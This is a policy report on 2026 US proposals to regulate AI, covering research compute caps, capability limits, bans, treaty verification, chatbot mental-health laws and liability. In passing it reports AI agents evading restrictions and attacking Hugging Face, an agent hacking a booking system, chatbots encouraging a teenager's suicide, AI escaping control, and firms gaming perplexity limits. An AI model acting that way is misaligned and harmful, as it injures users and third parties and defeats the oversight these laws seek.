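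A percentage cap also favours companies with many customers. For each extra research chip, a company at the 20% limit has to use four more for other work. A rich company could do that by cutting its prices, but a research laboratory with few customers would have to shrink its research or move outside the state's jurisdiction. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about this type of cap.

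Companies have easier ways around the limit. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill counts operations and lets each company choose how to measure them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports the bill and has advised one of its sponsors. Many chips can do about twice as many operations per second when they use less precise numbers. For example, a company could have 300,000 chips doing precise research calculations and 700,000 serving customers at the faster, less precise rate. Research would use 30% of the chips but only 300,000 ÷ (300,000 + 1,400,000), or about 18%, of the operations, so the company would comply.

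The bill also would not stop a startup from doing AI research with a large developer's model, and the results could reach that developer. Lifland and colleagues think a more serious gap is that the bill's limits cover only models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. They think newly trained smaller models can probably already outperform the older, larger ones that companies would still be allowed to use, and they recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

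California's Office of Emergency Services would review the limits every quarter. From July 2027, it could also slow AI progress in other ways and require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. These requirements should prevent some arbitrary orders, but they would also give companies grounds for legal challenges.

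Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing. Independent verification of those reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit companies before then. Each violation could bring a daily fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. That percentage is also blank, so the maximum fine is uncertain. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it would be $500 million a day at 1% but $5 million a day at 0.01%.

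Lifland and colleagues think the bill might, "quite optimistically", slow development by a year or so. They also fear it will come too late, because their median forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher all fall in 2027. California's SB 11 would go further by imposing an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, introduced the same day, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

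### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

SB 27 would also require a developer to wait after the last change to a frontier model's weights before using the model to automate frontier research. During the wait, the developer could still train, test or sell the model, or use it for safety and security work. The bill leaves the length of the wait blank as well.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He would combine the wait with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training.

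A wait would matter most if development became very fast. Suppose each model does most of the work of building the next one, and the developer does nothing during a 75-day wait. A 12-month development cycle would lengthen only mildly, to about 14.5 months. A one-month cycle would lengthen to about 3.5 months, reducing the number of new generations in a year from 12 to between three and four.

The real delay would be shorter because the developer could keep working with its previous model and would lose only the extra help from the new one. That loss may be small when progress is ordinary, but it could be large after a sudden jump in research ability, when evaluators would most need the time.

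Ten weeks is enough to run many tests and question staff about odd results. But a fixed wait would end on schedule even if evaluators had found a problem, so the law would also need Amodei's blocking power. Because the wait restarts whenever the weights change, a regulator would have to decide whether a small correction should require another ten weeks. Without an exception, developers might hesitate to fix a minor safety fault.

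### Limits on what a model can do

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from early December 2026, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require human oversight. Limiting capabilities addresses the danger more directly than limiting chips, because a company could not get around the limit by discovering a better training method. But officials would need a way to measure capability, and there is no agreed way to do that.

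On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure.

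Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability the model gave to each actual next token. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

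The measure is attractive because it gives a single number that a developer can calculate throughout training. Unlike an exam, it remains informative when the best models can answer nearly every question correctly. Developers can also predict it fairly well from the size of a training run, so they would know in advance whether they were likely to cross a limit.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but he raised three objections. One was that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable. A model can become much better at hacking or research by working longer on each problem or by using tools, without getting better at predicting text.

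Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. One reason is that perplexity depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. If a model gives a passage a total probability of 1/4,096, its perplexity is 2 when the passage has 12 tokens and 4 when it has six. A regulator could fix this by measuring prediction per character and keeping the test passages secret. It would be harder to catch a company that deliberately made its model worse at predicting ordinary text while preserving the model's other skills.

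His third objection is that such a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Reinforcement learning can add skills without lowering perplexity, so a company near the limit would have good reason to rely on it. This is worrying because OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, which contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

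Perplexity is also a weak measure for limiting how far AI exceeds people. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* that even fairly small models of that time predicted the next token better than people did. Every current model is therefore far past the human level on this task, so that level cannot show when a model becomes more capable than people in general. Perplexity might still serve as an early warning that triggers closer tests, but a law that relied on it alone would mostly change how companies train their models.

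Microsoft also proposes legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities, and safeguards on AI research that become stricter as the research becomes more autonomous. Newsweek quotes the head of its AI business, Mustafa Suleyman, as writing that governments must "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" during 2027.

### The case for a ban and the case against it

Supporters of a ban argue that a limit that rises as safeguards improve depends on people judging those safeguards correctly, and that they may have no chance to correct a mistake about a superintelligent system. Some people who build AI systems agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Employees see things that legislators do not, but those who signed a statement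 for the bill are not a representative sample.

A ban would also remove the reward for being first to build the banned systems. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports SB 27, said companies neglect basic safety practices because they are "not willing to risk falling behind". Any rule that binds all companies, such as required approval before release, would ease that fear, so this argument supports a ban only if a weaker limit would fail.

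The strongest argument against a permanent ban is that a system better than any human scientist might cure diseases that kill millions of people every year. The ban would give that up even if researchers later learned to control such systems. Sanders's earlier bill for a moratorium on building AI data centres, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites a more flexible proposal. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely, along with strong public support. Those conditions would be hard to meet, but researchers would know what they had to achieve. Congress could also repeal a permanent ban, though it would have no agreed test for when to do so.

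Progress could jump when the temporary pause ends, because companies could keep buying chips for their existing products during the pause. If they doubled their chips every year for two years, they would restart with four times as many, just as the new department was learning its job. A cap on research chips after the pause would reduce this danger.

Supporters of a ban need to show that it would reduce the risk of disaster enough to justify its cost. Suppose a ban costs the United States $1 trillion a year in lost benefits, about 3% of its economic output, and halves the risk of an AI disaster that kills everyone in the country. At the earlier value of $4.4 quadrillion for those lives, the ban is worthwhile if the yearly probability of the disaster is above about 1 in 2,200. The surveyed researchers' median estimate works out at about 1 in 2,000, so the benefits would barely exceed the cost.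 If developers elsewhere carried on and the ban reduced the risk by only a tenth, the required probability would be 1 in 440, and the cost would far exceed the benefits. The $1 trillion is a guess, but the comparison shows that the case for a ban depends heavily on what other countries do.

### Checking compliance in other countries

Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls against countries that might build it. The usual objection to domestic limits is that the US could fall behind China, and an agreement would answer that objection only if each country could detect cheating by the other.

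Inspectors have some advantages. Advanced AI chips come from very few factories, most of them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments could therefore count many of the chips before anyone used them. Large data centers are also hard to hide. One million chips that each draw about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, need about 1.5 gigawatts, more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment.

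Smaller projects are much easier to conceal. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining a quadrillion operations a second, could reach SB 27's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 12 days. They would need only about 15 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building could draw without attracting attention. As training methods improve, a project of that size could produce more dangerous models, so an agreement would have to cover smaller and smaller sites.

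Inspectors can't tell from outside what a data centre is doing. An operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and run forbidden experiments on the same day. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its containers, but AI inspectors have no equivalent way to track a calculation.

Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a partial solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors could examine a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check the records. If a country secretly used 5% of a million declared chips for a forbidden project, inspectors who examined 100 chips at random would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of finding at least one of those chips.

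If those 50,000 chips were in an undeclared building, the same inspectors could not find the project without good records of chip sales, help from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice. Governments would be reluctant to grant that right, because the same data centres may do military work. Shavit's method would also require changes to the chips or their software, and millions of chips without those changes are already in use.

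Without inspections, a country can violate a treaty for years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Other governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect its laboratories, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

An agreement could be useful even if it missed some small projects. If the most dangerous systems still need hundreds of thousands of chips, inspectors who could find only large sites would delay them, because cheats would have to work slowly with fewer chips. That gives the United States a reason to negotiate early, while the largest data centres still matter most. It would also have to let foreign inspectors into its own data centres, and the American proposals contain little detail so far on how that would work.

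## How do lawmakers deal with AI that harms individual people's health?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Raine did, according to Assemblymember Wicks's office (2026). The catastrophic-risk bills would not cover his death or a series of similar ones because of their 50-person threshold and single-incident rule. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that kills even one person, but a chatbot's harmful answer to a teenager probably isn't a loss of control.

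Lawmakers have addressed AI that harms individual people's health through rules for companion chatbots, limits on AI therapy, and medical-device regulation. Which of these applies depends largely on how a company designs and describes its product. Companies know this, and McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology firms are trying to get some of their main products exempted from state rules.

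### California's chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". ChatGPT probably qualifies, even though most people use it for purposes other than companionship. The law exempts bots that only do customer service or office work, game characters that cannot discuss mental health, and simple voice assistants.

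The operator must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing suicidal content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take steps to prevent sexual content. From July 2027, it must report each year how many crisis referrals it made. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

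On September 10, 2026, Governor Newsom signed a stricter law for under-18s, SB 1119, known as "Adam's Law". Most of it applies from July 2027. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) limits children's chatbot use to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support, or discouraging the child from confiding in an adult. A company that does not check ages must give every user these protections. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue for actual damages.

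Under California's chatbot law, an operator faced with a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by a child must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must also notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. The first duty is weaker than Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which said that operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm.

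A good reason to give operators this choice is that most alerts could be false. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the same share applies to a million children, and a detector catches 95% of those at risk but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 1,425 children correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so about one alert in eight would be right. The false alerts would do little damage if the operator responded by offering a helpline, but could do a lot if it messaged a violent parent.

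The law also appears to have a drafting gap. A California State Assembly analysis records a complaint from TechNet, an industry group, that SB 1119 overlapped with SB 243. The final text deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, six months before most of the replacement duties take effect. The general suicide protocol stays in force, but the break reminders and the measures against sexual content would lapse until July.

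### The GUARD Act and other federal bills

The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), or GUARD Act, would bar minors from using AI companions. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). As of late June, the full Senate had not voted on it.

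The committee's text, dated May 11, covers chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved that they were an adult. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $250,000. The text would also make it a crime, with the same maximum fine, to make a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it solicits or coerces minors to commit suicide. The original bill also covered chatbots that encouraged adults to kill themselves, but the committee limited the crime to cases involving minors.

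The digital-rights group EFF warned that the original bill could impose age checks on nearly every public chatbot. The committee partly addressed this concern by requiring checks only for companion chatbots. But an ordinary assistant that remembers its users and responds sympathetically to their troubles might still count as a companion, and adults would then have to identify themselves before using it.

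Congress has several milder proposals. The KIDS Act, which the House passed in June, is in a package that some senators have called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. A Senate committee has advanced four other proposals. Senators Curtis and Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes that bill's emphasis on safety, privacy and parental control. Senators Kim and Husted introduced a bill on companion chatbots in July.

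### Limits on AI therapists

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent before using it with a recorded session. They may not let AI conduct therapy, make therapeutic decisions, or "detect emotions or mental states". A professional must approve any treatment plan written by AI. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

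The law's sponsor, Bob Morgan, told Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025) that the state would shut down any bot "pretending to be a therapist". ChatGPT usually doesn't pretend to be one. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and its definition of therapeutic communication requires a clinical or professional setting. The law therefore probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that comforts someone at home, and it probably wouldn't have covered Raine's conversations.

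Illinois's ban on detecting mental states is also hard to defend. A therapist there cannot use software to look for signs of suicide risk in a client's messages, while California requires chatbot companies to respond to those signs.

Other states have chosen either prohibition or disclosure rules. According to Quartz (2026), Nevada fines violators of its ban up to $15,000, while Utah allows mental-health chatbots that disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) reports five new restrictive laws in 2026, including Colorado's and Maine's.

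### When software counts as a medical device

Under federal law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, as with a program that looks for tumours in scans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise such a product before sale unless the risk is low, and it asks for more evidence as the risk rises. Congress has exempted software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can check the reasoning. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to leave more products of both kinds outside its review.

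The manufacturer of a medical device must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. This duty does not apply to a general chatbot that nobody sells as a treatment, even if it gives a depressed user the same advice as an authorised device.

By November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI to treat mental illness. The cost of authorisation can drive careful companies out of the market. The Woebot app, a chatbot that delivered scripted exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, closed in June 2025. Its founder blamed the expense and difficulty of meeting FDA requirements.

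| Rule | What triggers it | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California), October 2025 | Chatbot able to meet social needs | Suicide protocol | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | In force |
| SB 1119 (California), September 2026 | Companion chatbot open to minors | Time limits, crisis response, safer design | $15,000 per child per violation, plus damages | Mostly applies from July 2027 |
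| GUARD Act, text of May 11, 2026 | AI companion | Check ages and exclude minors | $250,000 per violation | Passed committee |
| Public Act 104-0054 (Illinois), August 2025 | Offer of therapy | Licensed professional must conduct it | $10,000 per violation | In force |
| US medical-device law | Intended medical use | Authorisation and injury reports | Seizure, court orders and fines | In force |

### The European definition of a serious incident

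The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for both harm to one person and damage to a whole society. It defines the term as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

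The Act uses this definition both for high-risk systems, such as many medical devices, and for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A companion chatbot is not automatically high-risk, but if it runs on one of the largest models, the model's developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The code of practice sets a shorter reporting deadline for infrastructure disruptions, a more urgent public danger, than for deaths.

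If a European teenager died as Raine did, the developer would have to consider whether it had reason to suspect that its model contributed. Under California's laws, the developer would have to count its crisis referrals and preserve the conversation, but neither SB 243 nor SB 1119 would require it to report the death to the state. The state will open a public complaints channel by 2028, but this will help only if a family knows that the chatbot was involved.

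### Did chatbots cause the deaths?

Several families, including Megan Garcia's, have sued AI companies. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, formed an emotional relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI before he died, according to StateScoop. A federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed in May 2025. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and several similar cases in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

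Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot told him more than 100 times to seek help. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* explains that California no longer lets a defendant argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A family still has to prove that the product contributed to the death.

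Some chatbot users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. Worldwide, about nine people per 100,000 die this way each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week. The estimate is rough because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age and nationality. Still, many of these people will have talked to a chatbot shortly before their deaths, so a few dozen known cases cannot show whether chatbots have raised the suicide rate.

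Transcripts can show, for example, that a chatbot told an isolated boy to hide his pain from his family, and a psychologist can explain how that might make a suicide attempt more likely. But nobody can observe what he would have done without the chatbot, or count the people whom a chatbot persuaded to put off an attempt. In the example above, even an effect of 1% would mean 720 extra deaths a year, which ordinary changes in national suicide rates could easily hide.

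The evidence on loneliness has a similar problem. StateScoop cites an MIT Media Lab study in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but not how long they used the chatbot, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more.

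Companies could produce better evidence by introducing a new safeguard for a random half of users first and comparing how often each half later showed signs of crisis. To measure deaths, independent researchers would need to link conversations to death records under strict privacy rules. None of the US laws in the table requires this.

### What chatbots tell people in crisis

Bad chatbot replies are easier to measure than their consequences. McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, after 13 clinicians had rated each question's risk. ChatGPT and Claude mostly handled the safest and most dangerous questions as the clinicians would have wanted. All three chatbots were inconsistent on the questions in between, which are probably the hardest for a company to write rules for.

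The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT in 2025 with prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53% of 1,200 replies harmful. Its researchers chose prompts likely to expose failures, so a typical teenager would see a much lower rate.

OpenAI tested its own models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. A version of GPT-5 from October 2025 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. The clinicians who helped judge the replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so some of the remaining failures are matters of opinion. Developers have since replaced all of these models. The improvement suggests that companies can reduce the harm a good deal when they try, which is a strong argument for requiring them by law to make the effort.

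### Can a chatbot treat depression?

Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College built. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks of Therabot or to a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. This 3.5-point difference would matter to most patients, and it lasted at least another month.

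The trial does not show that an unsupervised chatbot is safe. The researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic. Staff read the conversations and intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct bad replies. People on a waiting list also know they are not getting treatment, so part of the difference may come from the attention and hope that any treatment provides.

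To address that problem, McFadyen and colleagues (2025) ran a later trial in which 540 adults used either a generative AI app or digital workbooks based on the same kind of therapy. The app's users returned more than twice as often, but their symptoms improved about as much as the workbook group's over six weeks. A good chatbot may therefore be most useful to people who would not finish a workbook. Neither trial compared a chatbot with a human therapist.

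### What a ban would take away

Many people who use a chatbot for support have no therapist. In a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, about 13% had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and most of those had found the advice helpful. Supporters quoted in Pluribus News' *Can a chatbot be your therapist?* argue that chatbots can fill gaps left by the shortage of professionals. ITIF, a think tank whose donors include technology companies, makes a similar case in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) for letting minors use companions as tutors, coaches and therapists.

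Users' feeling that a chatbot helped them is weak evidence of benefit, because they may like a chatbot that flatters them even if it makes them worse. The trials are better evidence, but they tested supervised tools on adults who were not in crisis, so they provide little support for leaving a suicidal 14-year-old alone with a companion designed to keep the conversation going. The GUARD Act's ban therefore has a stronger basis than Illinois's, although time limits and crisis duties would restrict children less, if they worked.

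Illinois restricts the wrong products, because its law keeps AI therapy products from the public but leaves general chatbots available. A company that openly offers therapy is more likely to employ clinicians, run trials and watch for emergencies. An uninsured adult in Chicago may therefore lose access to a tested tool and turn to an untested one. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would exempt clinical research at academic medical centres, which would at least let researchers there run trials like Dartmouth's.

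SB 1119 handles this better. It bars chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless the FDA regulates them as medical devices for that purpose, so a developer with good evidence has a way into the market, though a narrow and expensive one. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that conflicting rules could make compliance harder without protecting children. Several states could still ban a product after its developer had paid for FDA authorisation.

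### One system for both kinds of harm?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test the complaint that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms. Reading headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms. The result may not apply to Congress, because legislators' time is more limited than survey respondents' attention. But some legislators are working on both problems. Hawley and Blumenthal sponsored both the GUARD Act and S. 2938, Schiff sponsored the MONITOR Act and co-sponsored the SAFE KIDS Act, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan co-wrote SB 1119 before introducing AB 1.

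The two problems also share technical causes. OpenAI acknowledged after Raine's death that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The same weakness could help someone who spends hours trying to get weapon instructions from a model. A regulator that received reports of both problems could notice the pattern sooner than two agencies that each received only one kind.

The main difficulty with a shared reporting system is the number of reports. The FDA receives more than two million reports about medical devices a year. If AI companies reported every suicide with a possible chatbot connection, officials could have thousands of cases to read for each AI system that escaped from a test environment, and could miss the escape. Officials could still use a single reporting form and send the cases to separate teams, with clinicians reading about deaths and security experts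 reading about stolen model weights.

A shared duty of care would be harder to write. Congress could extend the duty that senators discussed in September from catastrophic risks to any foreseeable death or serious injury. A company would then have to take reasonable precautions against both catastrophes and harm to individuals. These precautions have little in common, since time limits would not stop a model from breaking into a power company and guarding model weights would not have helped Raine. A more modest option would be to follow SB 1119, which accepts an audit done for another law if the scope is substantially similar. Auditors could examine a company's testing records and chain of command once, then bring in child psychologists and biosecurity experts for the parts that differ.

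## Who would be liable when an AI system causes harm?

The threat of a lawsuit can restrain a developer without requiring officials to approve its models. A company that expects to pay for the damage its models do has a reason to prevent it, and usually knows better than a regulator how to do so cheaply. The Trump administration prefers this approach to new safety rules. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

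It is uncertain whether developers are currently liable for harm their AI systems cause. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for the damage a rogue AI agent does or how careful its developer has to be.

### Negligence and strict liability

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming other people, and negligence is a failure to take them. The victim has to prove that the company owed the duty, that it was careless, and that this caused a real loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a rough test of carelessness, under which a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. By that test, a developer should spend $10 million on better monitoring if it removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a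 $50 billion loss, because the expected saving is $50 million.

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. For example, a demolition company that uses explosives must pay for a neighbour's cracked walls no matter how careful it was.

In a negligence case, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable, probably by obtaining internal records. Under strict liability, it would mainly have to show that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, and OpenAI has already published most of the evidence for that. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls the choice between the two standards a core dispute.

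Strict liability would shift the risk from society to the companies seeking revenue from AI, as Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues. Juries would also not have to decide which safety measures were good enough, which researchers disagree about. But developers would have to pay even for harm that nobody knew how to prevent.

### Where existing law falls short

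Hacking is a crime, but the main US hacking law requires proof of intent. Axios describes an Australian case in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. In a case like this, intent to hack may be hard to prove against the man, who wanted a place in the class, or the developer, who wanted a useful product, and a court cannot convict software. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

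Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that judges could apply old civil liability principles to AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. In the case over Sewell Setzer's death, the judge accepted that a chatbot app could count as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats that decision as part of a wider trend.

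There is also a gap in liability for cyberattacks, because American negligence law usually does not compensate people who lose only money, without injury or damage to their property. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, California's Supreme Court rejected such claims from local businesses that had lost customers. Courts might also reject claims from shops that could not take payments because an AI agent had disabled their bank.

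### The federal liability bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in late September 2025. It would let people sue over AI systems much as they sue over faulty cars, for a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* says a company could not use its contracts to waive its customers' rights or unreasonably limit its liability. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer (a business that uses someone else's model in its own service) could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and able to pay.

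A year later, Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy proposed a bill on hacking by AI agents. Developers and operators could face both criminal and civil liability, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Accounts differ on what would make them liable. Roll Call describes "reckless" design or deployment, while Stanciuc describes a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that never considered the risk could avoid liability under the first standard but not the second.

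According to Targeted News Service, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties, such as Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test, to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. The developer could presumably still argue that its agent did not cause the loss, or that the loss was smaller than the victim claimed.

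The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from early December 2026, would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models. The July attack easily fits that description. It is less clear whether deliberate misuse does, because a terrorist who gets weapon instructions from a chatbot intends the result and the developer does not. The rule would cover nearly all misuse if only the developer's intentions count, but if the user's count too, victims could sue only the terrorist, who would rarely be able to pay.

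| Measure | Who would be liable | What a victim must prove, besides the harm and its cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Developers, and some deployers | A defect, missing warning, broken promise or unreasonable danger |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, announced September 29, 2026 | Developers and users of agents that hack | Reckless design or deployment, in Roll Call's account |
| CLAIM Act, draft of October 7, 2026 | Developers | No carelessness |
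| SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2026 | Developers | That the model's action was unintended |

### Criminal liability in California

White reports that the bills California legislators introduced on December 7, 2026 include one on developer liability, which Attorney General Rob Bonta supports. Focal News, a local outlet, describes a proposal to hold developers criminally liable if their models escape human control.

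A law that makes it a crime to let an AI system escape has to specify what the developer must have known. Prosecutors would seldom win if they had to prove that managers knowingly ignored the danger, but if they had to prove only that the system escaped, they could convict a careful company. American law sometimes allows such harsh convictions. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to fix the problem. He received only a small fine, though, and courts are much less willing to send people to prison without proof of a guilty mind.

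A criminal penalty reaches executives personally, so it can deter them even when the company could not pay for the damage. But it might make staff afraid to record or report an escape, and SB 53 depends on developers reporting their own incidents. As a compromise, California could reduce the punishment for a developer that reported an escape at once, much as American pilots can usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report an accidental violation.

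### Shields in return for compliance

In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) calls immunity the "carrot" of liability policy. Legislators would protect a company from lawsuits if it accepted audits or disclosed how its system works.

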